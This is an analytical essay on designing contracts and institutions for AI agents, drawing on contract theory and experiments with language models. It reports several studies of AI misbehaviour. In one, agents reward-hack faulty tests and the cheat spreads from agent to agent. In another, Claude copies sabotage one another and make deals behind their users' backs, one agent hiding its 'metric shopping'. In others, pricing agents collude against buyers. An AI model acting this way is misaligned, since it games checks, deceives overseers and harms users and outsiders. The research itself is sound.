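Courts, registers and contracts developed among people, who can't duplicate themselves. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that familiar institutions are therefore a small sample of the possible ones. They describe an institution by features such as which positions exist, who has which rights and duties, who receives what information, and which facts persist over time. A designer can change one feature and see what kind of institution results. For example, a sealed-bid auction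 and an open one allocate goods by the same rule but differ in what bidders know about one another's offers.

They illustrate this with a route-planning program whose owner makes an exact copy of it. The copy could become a new supplier that takes on jobs and gets paid for them. It could remain the property of the owner, who licenses it and collects the fee while temporary agents without accounts do the work. Or it could become a successor that shares each duty with the original, so that either one can fulfil the duty for both. In a simulation with 64 jobs, all three arrangements produced the same work at the same times, but different parties owned the copy, owed the work and received the money.

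The simulation shows that the three arrangements are coherent enough to run, but not which is best. No job failed, so the duties never mattered, though they would matter most when a job fails. Under the licensing arrangement, the owner receives the payment, but the duty to do the job falls on a temporary agent that owns nothing and then disappears. Customers would have nobody to claim from unless another rule made the owner responsible for failures. Gurney and Morstatter say they expect their set of questions to be wrong in many ways.

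*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) offers more practical advice in seven principles, drawn mostly from research on human institutions. It illustrates them with scientific publishing, where AI agents can now write papers much faster than anyone can review them.

| Principle | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | An agent's operator earns the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Operators may write superficial reviews or trade favours |
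| Authority must be open to challenge | Editors keep their position by performing well, and authors can appeal | Established editors may gather power, and appeals may repeat their biases |
| Separate different functions | One process checks whether a paper is sound, another how much attention it deserves | The separate parts still have to work together |
| Keep judgments independent | Reviewers use different models and judge before seeing one another's views | Agents that seem different may share the same errors |
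| Reward criticism and correction | Failed replications count, and later papers carry a link to them | Rivals may flood the system with pointless challenges |
| People set the goals | A public body chooses the research problems and agents choose the methods | Agents may chase whatever the goal measures |
| Test and revise the rules | Similar groups of agents work under different rules | Rules that work separately may fail in combination |

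These are sensible starting points, but several depend on participants having a lasting identity, which is easier to require of people than of AI agents. A human reviewer who does careless work risks a reputation built over years, but an operator can replace a discredited agent with a copy under a new name. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations to be responsible for their agents, with records of what the agents did and which models they used. This makes the first two principles more workable, provided that an operator can't register again under another name.

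There is still little evidence for the principles as a package. Törnberg runs an experimental journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, which applies five of them. Its rules are machine-readable and a public log records each decision, so researchers could change one rule and compare what happens. He reports no results yet. He also points out that such experiments can measure whether agents keep to the goals people set for them but can't establish whether those goals are legitimate.

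## Incomplete contracts: what the terms cannot tell apart

A contract can depend only on facts that someone can describe in advance and check afterwards. It is incomplete if its terms can't distinguish all the situations that call for different actions. The limit of 100 queries a minute, for example, is the same on a quiet morning and a busy one, so it can be wrong for one of them even if software enforces it perfectly.

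### Why contracts have gaps

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from the observation that parties often can't describe future events precisely enough for a court to establish later which one happened. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, lists this as one of three usual explanations for gaps in contracts. The others are that nobody foresaw the event and that writing a clause for it would have cost too much.

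The deal in which B's principal pays A to reroute its queries could suffer from all of them. B's agent observes how much A's traffic slows it down, but the only proof may be a log that B's own principal keeps. The database's design may change in a way that neither side imagined. Negotiating a clause for every kind of traffic might cost more than the deal is worth. Parties also leave terms vague on purpose, to keep some discretion.

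In the catering negotiations described earlier, Sajja and Zimmermann found that the AI agents left out contingencies they could have written in ordinary language. One might expect fewer gaps, since AI agents can draft clauses for almost nothing. The agents' contracts were also worth less than those of a simple programmed negotiator that made gradual concessions.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, uses the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to explain why gaps in contracts matter. The contract requires pure coal but can't list every impurity, and ten years later ash turns out to be a problem. The mine may be within its rights to deliver coal with a lot of ash, and it can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant can't cheaply get coal from anywhere else. Economists call this "hold-up". A plant that expects it may instead locate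 halfway between several mines and pay more for transport.

Hart and Sanford Grossman concluded that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. If the plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal. But the mine's manager then has less reason to look for better ways to dig, since the plant can take the gains. A company that builds its business around one supplier's AI agent is in much the same position as the plant.

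### Work that nobody measures

Some gaps concern a party's actions rather than the events that affect it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains that if a principal could see an agent's action and prove it in court, it could pay for the right action and penalise all others. Otherwise, pay has to depend on results, which also reflect luck. Holmström showed in 1979 that an extra signal is worth adding to such a contract if it carries information about the action that the result doesn't already contain. An AI agent's logs often provide such a signal.

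Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the part of a job that can be measured may be worse than not rewarding results at all. Suppose a teacher works eight hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. The school wants her to teach arithmetic, which a test can measure, and curiosity, which no test can. It values the day at the hours spent on arithmetic multiplied by the hours spent on curiosity. On a fixed salary she is willing to split the day evenly, which is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, she spends all eight hours on arithmetic, and the day is worth 8 × 0 = 0.

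In a simple version of their model, the agent chooses efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximise

$$\alpha_1 t_1+\alpha_2 t_2-C(t_1,t_2),$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the rates of pay and $C$ is the cost of effort to the agent. Nobody can measure the second task, so $\alpha_2=0$. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, a higher $\alpha_1$ lowers $t_2$. The employer may therefore do best with a flat salary. Another solution is to split the job, so that one person does the measured tasks for a bonus and someone else does the unmeasured ones for a salary. That is easier with software than with teachers, because a principal can run a second agent to look after whatever the first one's reward leaves out.

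### Reward functions as contracts

A designer's instructions to an AI system have the same weakness. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, to an incomplete contract.

Contracts between people work better than their wording alone would, because law and custom supply implied terms. A worker hired to move boxes will walk around a vase in his path even if his contract doesn't mention it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can use law and custom to fill the gaps in their instructions, as people do.

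*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and an agent whose reward depends on only $J<L$ of them. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

Suppose, for example, that the person's utility is $U=\ln x_1+\ln x_2$ and the two features share a fixed supply, so $x_1+x_2=10$. The reward depends only on $x_1$.

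| $x_1$ (rewarded) | $x_2$ (omitted) | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Early on, the person gains from the agent's work, so the omission is hard to notice. Past the midpoint, every further step harms the person, and the total harm has no limit. The result holds only if the features compete and losing the omitted one can do unlimited harm. If the person's utility were $x_1+x_2$, the omission would do no harm.

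Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the reward refer to the full state of the world can help, and so can letting the person keep revising the reward as results come in. A person who checked at the midpoint could stop the agent there.

An objective can also fail because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate step and a large one for reaching the real goal. The agent may earn the most by staying at the intermediate step forever, since a small reward at every moment can add up to more than a large one that comes rarely.

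### Two days that look the same to the contract

This example again involves A and B, and leaves out the ordinary users for now. This time, A's gain from heavy use and the harm to B both depend on how busy the day is. The table compares heavy use with light use.

| Day | Gain to A's principal | Loss to B's principal | Best choice for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 | 1 | Heavy use |
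| Busy | 6 | 9 | Light use |

Both agents know whether a day is quiet or busy, but the software that enforces their contract sees only A's queries, so it can impose only one charge for heavy use. That charge must be at most 4 to allow heavy use on quiet days and at least 6 to prevent it on busy days.

With a charge below 4, A uses the service heavily every day, and the two principals together lose 3 on each busy day compared with the best choice. With a charge above 6, A never uses it heavily, and they lose 3 on each quiet day. If half the days are busy, they lose an average of 1.5 a day under either charge. A charge of 5 is worse than both, because A then uses the service heavily only on busy days, and they lose 3 every day.

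Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, generalise this problem. They sort all possible states of the world $\omega$ into cells. A mechanism $M$, which can be any contract or set of rules, must treat all the states in a cell alike. They call a cell "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in every state in it, as with the quiet and busy days. Let $W^*(\omega)$ be the highest total payoff the agents could reach in state $\omega$, and $\overline{W}(M,\omega)$ the total in the best equilibrium that selfish agents have under $M$. The "cooperation gap" is the average difference:

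$$\Delta(M)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[W^*(\omega)-\overline{W}(M,\omega)\big].$$

The theorem is that the gap $\Delta(M)$ is positive for every mechanism $M$ that fits the cells. A corollary gives a single lower bound $\eta>0$ such that $\Delta(M)\geq\eta$ for every such mechanism.

### How much of the result is in the assumption

Incontractible cells alone don't produce the gap. Suppose A gains 4 from heavy use on busy days too. A charge of exactly 4 then leaves A indifferent every day, so the best choice is an equilibrium on both kinds of day. The gap is measured at the best equilibrium, so it is zero.

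Huang and colleagues therefore also assume that, under every mechanism, there are states with positive probability in which no best combination of actions is an equilibrium. Given this assumption, the rest of the proof is short. Selfish agents must fall short of the best total in those states and can't exceed it in the others, so the average gap is positive. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything, or if it can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

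In a strict social dilemma, where a party always gains by defecting, either of two conditions provably makes the assumption true. The first is that a party can defect from the best plan and leave the same evidence as if it had followed the plan. Any payment is then the same either way, so it can't discourage defection. The second is that the gain from defecting exceeds the largest difference in payment that the mechanism can impose. Both conditions are common in practice. The second resembles the problem in liability law of a company that can't pay for all the harm it does.

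The floor is less secure. To derive it, Huang and colleagues take the smallest loss $\gamma$ that any less-than-best combination of actions causes and multiply it by the probability of the least likely state:

$$\Delta(M)\ge p_{\min}\,\gamma.$$

This works if each agent settles on a definite action. It can fail if agents randomise.

Suppose A has promised light use, and B's agent can find out whether A kept the promise only by running a check that costs 1. As in the original example, heavy use gains A's principal 4 and costs B's principal 5. The best outcome is light use and no check, but that is not an equilibrium, because A would break the promise if B never checked. Now suppose A must pay B a fine of 100 if a check catches it. In equilibrium, A breaks the promise 1 per cent of the time, just often enough to make checking worthwhile for B, and B checks 4 per cent of the time, just often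 enough to make A willing to keep the promise. Compared with the best outcome, the principals together lose an average of 0.05 a day, or 0.005 if the fine is 1,000.

No fine closes the gap completely, but large enough fines can make it arbitrarily small unless something limits them. In May, Huang and colleagues wrote that no "realistic" mechanism could eliminate the loss. The conference version of their paper, *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, replaces "realistic" with "common", which makes the claim safer.

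### Letting the parties fill the gaps

The charges in the two-day example didn't depend on what B's agent knows. Suppose the contract instead lets B's agent permit heavy use for a fee of 2. On a quiet day the fee is more than B's loss of 1 and less than A's gain of 4, so B gives permission and A pays. On a busy day B refuses, because 2 doesn't cover a loss of 9. The average loss of 1.5 disappears, although the software still can't tell the days apart. As in Hart's theory, the result depends on who has the right to decide when the contract doesn't specify what to do.

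Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, take this idea much further. They argue that parties who cannot describe future events need not lose anything as a result, provided they can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs. The parties write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once the events occur. The difficulty is getting them to report those payoffs honestly.

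Maskin describes a procedure for this. Suppose rerouting is worth 5 to B's principal on some days and 2 on others, both agents know which, and the price rises with the value B announces. B can lower the price by announcing 2 when the true value is 5. The contract therefore lets A challenge the announcement. If A does, B pays A a fine of 20 and then chooses between rerouting at a price of 3 and no rerouting.

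If the true value is 5, B takes the rerouting, which reveals the lie. If it is 2, B declines the rerouting, and A must pay 40 to a third party for a false accusation, which leaves A worse off by 20. A therefore challenges only lies. B expects this and tells the truth, so nobody pays a fine.

The mechanism can fail if A and B are able to renegotiate. Before A hands 40 to a third party, both would rather split the money between themselves. But if B expects to get 20 from the split, it will turn down the rerouting even when it has lied, and A can no longer expose the lie. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties could commit themselves not to renegotiate. If they can't, a gamble can replace the fine, with equal chances that A pays B a large sum or receives it. B gains nothing from this on average, but the risk still punishes A if A is cautious. An AI agent that maximises its average payoff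 wouldn't mind the gamble, so this solution would fail for some of the agents that people are likely to build.

Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds with a model in which incompleteness does matter. Hart later wrote that the model requires parties who don't mind risk, can't use a third party and can always renegotiate, and he found these assumptions uncomfortably strong. His main evidence against Maskin and Tirole is that, 18 years after their paper, he knew of nobody who used such procedures. He concluded that people aren't fully rational. Tirole (1999) had noted a related tension in the theory, which assumes both that people are fully rational and that contracting is costly for them. Maskin conceded that it may be too much to expect people to forecast all their payoffs.

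AI agents might use a procedure like Maskin's even though people don't, because software could run it in a fraction of a second. The procedure covers events that the parties couldn't describe in advance, but it doesn't help when only one of them knows the relevant fact. Maskin says that facts a court can't check may still keep the parties from the best outcome.

### Games with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested their theory with five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. The models played 27,000 one-shot games, half of them Prisoner's Dilemmas and half Stag Hunts. The researchers instructed some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither goal.

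In half the games, each agent also chose high or low effort, and contracts couldn't mention effort. The table shows the payoffs in one Prisoner's Dilemma that fits the researchers' formula, after a contract has ruled out open defection.

| | Other agent: high effort | Other agent: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| Low effort | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Each agent gains 2 by slacking while the other works hard, and no payment tied to the visible action can change that. These games therefore test hidden actions. High effort by both agents is always best, so the games don't test states that call for different actions, as the quiet and busy days do.

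Without a contract, selfish agents would both defect and get −2 each, a total of −4. With the contract, the best equilibrium has one agent working hard and the other slacking, for a total of 19 out of a possible 20. A contract that only rules out defection can therefore recover 23 of the 24 points that selfish agents would otherwise lose. But a game counted as a success only if its total was 20, so a game that ended with 19 counted as a failure.

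The next table gives the percentage of hidden-effort games that succeeded. The agents negotiated for up to five turns. In the enforced version, a separate model turned their agreement into a program that could fine the agents or override their visible actions.

| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | No goal given | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 39 | 87 | 100 |
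| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, enforced | 32 | 82 | 98 |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 17 | 94 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15 | 28 | 100 |

With enforced contracts, Huang and colleagues report a gap between selfish and group-minded agents of 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in Stag Hunt. These figures differ slightly from the averages in the table. When the contract could cover every action, the gap was 16 points in both games and not statistically significant. The selfish agents mostly kept to the visible terms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they chose the cooperative action 82 per cent of the time but reached the best total in only about 40 per cent of games, because they put in too little effort.

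The difference in payoffs is smaller. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 per cent of what group-minded agents earned without contracts, and in Stag Hunt they earned 87 per cent.

The middle column matters most for practice, since few principals will tell an agent to care only about its own score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with no stated goal succeeded 9 per cent of the time without a contract and 89 per cent with an unenforced one, and enforcement did not improve on that. These agents put in effort that the contract couldn't mention, as though it contained the kind of implied term that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. A simpler explanation may be that they were following instructions, since a sample prompt included the instruction "Honor your commitment". Either way, once the agents had a contract, the gap between them and the group-minded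 ones was 11 to 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, not 60.

### Fishing with contracts

The other experiment ran the GovSim fishery 900 times, again with five agents. In some runs the stock doubled every month, as in the original, and in others it grew by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5 at random. Between zero and five of the agents were instructed to maximise the total catch, and the rest were selfish.

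Increasing the number of group-minded agents from zero to five raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the lake's fish stock last about four months longer. The highest sustainable catch over the year is 600 tons with steady growth. Unenforced agreements added roughly 30 tons to the catch. With steady growth, enforced agreements reduced the catch by 28 tons compared with having no contract.

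The enforced contracts did badly because the agents wrote very cautious limits and then kept them. One group limited each agent to 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons, whereas a full lake can sustain 10 tons each. The agents could change their contract every month, but they renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which an enforced contract was clearly inefficient. This counts against any theory in which the parties repair a poor contract as soon as both would gain.

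The fishery shows that these models draft and revise contracts poorly. It isn't evidence of incompleteness, because the agents could have written a good contract when growth was steady and didn't. Unenforced agreements also helped about as much when growth was random as when it was steady. We can therefore learn little from the fishery about the limits of well-drafted contracts.

A smaller test, on Grok 4.1 Fast alone, held the contract fixed and varied only whether the agents believed anyone would enforce it. When the agents expected enforcement, violations fell from 27 to 4 per cent in the one-shot games and from 85 to 51 per cent in the fishery.

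### Prosocial agents as a complement

Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts need help from "prosocial" agents, which give weight to other agents' payoffs as well as their own. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $W$ is the total for all the agents, a prosocial agent maximises

$$V_i=u_i+\lambda W,\qquad \lambda>0.$$

In the effort table, an agent that slacks while the other works hard gains 2 but lowers the total by 1, so it stops slacking once $\lambda$ reaches 2. At that point it values a dollar to the other agent only two thirds as much as a dollar to itself.

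One advantage is that no court has to observe the agent's effort, because the agent itself takes account of the harm from slacking. Huang and colleagues also prove that if all the agents are prosocial to a similar degree, an equilibrium that was already efficient remains an equilibrium. In a strict social dilemma, every agent earns more when all cooperate in the best way than in any selfish equilibrium.

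A prosocial agent still has to know what would help, and wanting to help B doesn't let A tell whether B is having a quiet day or a busy one. Altruism also doesn't always improve outcomes. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Caragiannis and others that a similar kind of altruism can make things worse in some congestion games, where people choose among routes that slow down as more people use them. They point out that these games aren't social dilemmas, since no choice is always the cooperative one. But agents crowding onto shared servers may resemble a congestion game at least as much as a prisoner's dilemma.

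A more serious problem is that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. In the effort table, a prosocial agent that always works hard earns 7 against a slacker, which earns 12. Each principal would therefore like every agent except its own to be prosocial, so the social dilemma returns when the principals choose their agents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse. They suggest that agents inspect one another's code before working together, but an operator could show one set of instructions and run another.

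The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that prosocial prompts and training can help when model providers and users choose to deploy them. Little suggests that models will be prosocial by default. Huang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from play in the simpler games, without contracts or a stated goal, and found it at or near zero for four of the five models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, clearly gave weight to the other player. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Huang's, emphasize group-level rules instead. The two positions are reasonably compatible, since rules that expose or exclude selfish agents would make it safer to deploy prosocial ones.

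We also learn little from the experiments about how to make such agents, because the researchers created them with a prompt. In the fishery, they told each agent that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. An agent that believes this has the same goal the researchers measured, so it gives up nothing by helping the others, and it was almost certain to succeed as long as the model could work out the best plan. It remains open whether training can produce agents that keep such a goal while a competitor takes advantage of them or their own principal asks for more.

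Finally, $W$ sums only the players' payoffs. Two perfectly prosocial agents would therefore both reroute their traffic and harm the ordinary users, as A and B would under the best contract between them.

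## Why formal interfaces miss diffuse and outside harms

A deal between A and B can hurt the 1,000 ordinary users even if nobody breaks a rule or hides anything, because the deal doesn't account for the users' losses.

A formal interface is the set of fixed channels, such as permissions, prices, contract terms and logs, through which agents deal with and answer to one another. The argument that such interfaces miss harm like the users' has four premises:

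1. An interface responds only to what it records.
2. It records only what its parties specify and can verify.
3. The parties gain by specifying effects on themselves, and usually gain nothing by specifying effects on anyone else.
4. Outsiders who each lose little do not find it worthwhile to become parties.

If all four premises hold, a formal interface does nothing about harm to outsiders who each lose little. But every premise has exceptions, and formal rules have sometimes addressed this kind of harm through those exceptions.

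### An interface responds only to what it records

Formal interfaces miss outside harms almost by definition. A database server counts queries, but it has no record of a student who gave up waiting for a page to load.

An interface can still protect people whose losses it doesn't record, provided those losses rise and fall with something it does record. Suppose A could choose only between heavy and light use. A's and B's principals together get 4 from heavy use and 5 from light use, so they would agree on light use for B's sake, which would also cut the users' loss from 10 to 1. Rerouting breaks this link because it protects B as well as light use does and leaves A's principal better off, but raises the users' loss to 12. The more options an agent can find, the more likely it is that one will satisfy the contract while shifting the harm to people the contract doesn't cover.

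### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

An agent can also do harm by changing how other agents behave, and ordinary contract terms don't name that effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this effect with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents in teams also saw a shared record of their teammates' code, normally labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

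Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, while 33 per cent of those in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

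Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution passes. Only the second explanation can explain why agents copy a cheat that they know the reviewer rejected.

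A contract could fine a principal for its own agent's bad code. It would not normally charge for the cheats that other agents copied, because nobody could list those in advance. The people who later rely on the faulty software are not parties to the contract. The agents in these experiments had no separate principals, but agents from different companies read one another's code in open-source projects.

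The shared record caused part of the harm because agents learned from it how to cheat, yet courts and auditors need a full record to trace a breach. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading, and auditors could keep a separate full copy. Warnings worked if they came before a cheat was recorded as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one already recorded as accepted.

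Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in a separate experiment, agents went on to a new problem within the same conversation. There, 70 per cent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record.

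Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most, Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. A principal's choice of model therefore affects how other principals' agents behave, and the principal has little reason to consider this either.

### The parties decide what to record

An interface can enforce a term only if somebody wrote it and somebody can check it. Outsiders often can't prove their individual losses. B's agent can log every delay that A causes it, but each ordinary user sees only a page that loads a fraction of a second late, which could have many causes. The operator could easily measure the combined delay, because all the traffic passes through its servers. But the operator isn't a party to the deal between A and B, who have no reason to ask for its figures.

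The agents sometimes write the terms without their principals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which three copies of a Claude model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They often fought, disabling one another's accounts or writing scripts that kept killing the others' processes.

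Claude Mythos 5 ended 98 per cent of its runs in a truce. In several runs, its agents agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent, working in Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour that language, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". A truce is much better than sabotage, but the agents made these deals without asking their users, so the losing agents' users became outsiders to a deal about their own work.

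Formal interfaces can capture diffuse and outside harms when someone other than the parties can write the rules. A company that owned a database and charged every user would notice the users' losses because its own revenue would fall. A legislature or regulator can also require agents to record an effect that none of their principals cares about.

### The parties gain by leaving others out

A and B have no ill will toward the ordinary users, and would accept light use if it made them no worse off. Price collusion is worse in this respect, because the sellers profit from the harm itself.

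*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly colluded on their own, setting prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt strongly affected how high the prices went, and the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

Anthropic later put three to eight agents into a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

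Competitors who agree on a minimum price generally break competition law, but parallel pricing without an agreement is not itself unlawful, as the law firm Linklaters points out in a discussion of AI agents. Buyers may pay the same price in both cases.

Cartels among agents can also collapse. Vending Times (2026) reports a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, and Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. Sellers in a cartel face a Prisoner's Dilemma because each gains by undercutting the others, and buyers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate. Enforcing contracts automatically would therefore help sellers collude, just as it helps A and B cooperate.

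### Two firms that divide a market

The *Institutional AI* project tested whether rules imposed from outside could protect buyers from collusion. Its experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two firms can each make two goods for $40 a unit, and the price of each good is $100 minus half the number of units sold. If both compete in both markets, each makes 40 units of each good. The price is $60, and each firm earns $1,600 a round. If they instead take one good each, each firm makes 60 units, sells them at $70 and earns $1,800 a round. Together the firms gain $400 a round, while the buyers lose $1,400. Dividing the markets this way is the best contract for the two firms, and they have no reason to include a term about the buyers.

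In the experiment, language models ran the two firms. They couldn't message each other, but they saw past prices, quantities, profits and market shares. *Institutional AI* used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six pairings, including each model with a copy of itself, and ran 90 games under each of three conditions. One condition had no rules, another added a written ban on collusion to the prompt, and the third used the project's governance graph, a public set of rules that attached penalties to signs of collusion.

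An ordinary program, not a language model, looked for those signs, which included firms changing output in step, firms specialising in one good, and one firm dominating the market for a good. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. It could return to good standing by competing again.

As with other penalties, the expected fine has to exceed the gain. In the example above, the lowest fine would be $630 and each firm gains $200 a round, so the program would have to catch a little under a third of colluding rounds.

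The experiment graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), according to how far firms specialised and dominated a good compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

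The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect on average. It lowered the grade when Grok-4 Fast played itself, from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60. In Abdullah X's experiment, by contrast, a detailed written rule stopped all violations. That rule covered a single recognisable act, sending a confidential file. A divided market develops through many small changes in output that may each look like ordinary business, so a model might fail to detect that it is breaking the ban. The models also differed, so the type of violation may not fully explain the different results.

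In the 90 games, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action against at least one firm in 81 games. The threat of a penalty evidently did not prevent most violations from the start.

The experiment also measured the buyers' benefit only indirectly. The grade depends on specialisation and market shares, which the program also watched, and not on what buyers lost. In the example above, each firm could make 30 units of each good. The price would still be $70 and each firm's profit $1,800, but neither firm would specialise or dominate, so the grade would show no collusion. Another of the program's signals might catch this, because it flags firms whose outputs stay unusually similar. The lower profits don't prove that buyers benefited either, since the fines account for part of the drop. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms might learn to game fixed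 thresholds.

The result is still a good counterexample to the claim that formal rules can't protect outsiders, because the rules plausibly helped the buyers, who took no part in the game. But the researchers wrote those rules, and two profit-maximising firms would not have chosen them.

### Contracts that make it costly to stay out

A contract can also harm people who could have signed it. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses one party that offers contracts to many others, each of whom cares what the rest sign. One application is exclusive dealing, in which a dominant seller pays buyers to promise not to buy from a rival.

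Suppose a dominant seller has three buyers. If a rival enters the market, each buyer saves 9 and the seller earns nothing. If the rival stays out, the seller earns 7 from each buyer. The rival enters only if at least two buyers are free to buy from it. The seller can therefore keep it out by paying two buyers 9 each to sign exclusive contracts, which costs 18, and then earn 21 from all three. The two who sign are no worse off, the third buyer loses 9, and the seller gains 3, so their combined payoff falls by 6.

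The outcome can be worse if the seller makes an offer to all three buyers. If each expects the other two to sign, each may sign for a token payment, because refusing alone won't bring in the rival. The buyers then lose 27 and the seller gains almost 21.

Segal's explanation is that, with public offers, the seller's profit equals

$$W-\sum_i r_i,$$

where $W$ is the total payoff of the seller and the buyers, and $r_i$ is what buyer $i$ would get by refusing. The seller can therefore gain by reducing what people get if they refuse, even if the total falls too. A company that dominated the market for AI agents' services could use the same method, by paying enough customers to deal only with it that a competitor could no longer start up.

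Segal's measure of efficiency covers only the parties who can receive offers. He notes that the measure loses its value as an ethical standard when the contracts affect anyone else, such as the final consumers of a product.

### Why people who lose a little stay out

Switching from rerouted to light use would add 8 a day to the total, since the users would gain 11 and A's principal would lose 3. But suppose each user has to spend 0.02 a day to stay informed, collect her share and check that A keeps its promise. For 1,000 users, that is 20 a day, which exceeds the gain of 8, so a deal to switch would not be worth making. A one-off cost of 20 would matter less, because any deal that lasted at least three days would recover it.

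If the daily cost of bargaining fell to 0.001 per user, the total would be only 1, and the deal would leave a net gain of 7. Each user would pay 0.004 and gain 0.011. But a user who refused to pay would keep the 0.004 and still get the faster service, as long as enough other users paid. Each user would therefore still prefer to let others pay, even though bargaining would cost almost nothing.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group won't act for their common interest unless someone compels them or gives them a separate reward for taking part. A small group has a better chance, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice when someone doesn't contribute. The principals of A and B have only each other to deal with, so they are the smallest possible group.

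Coase's argument seems to imply that the users should reach an agreement if bargaining is free, since they would all gain from one. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, reply that when an agreement is voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

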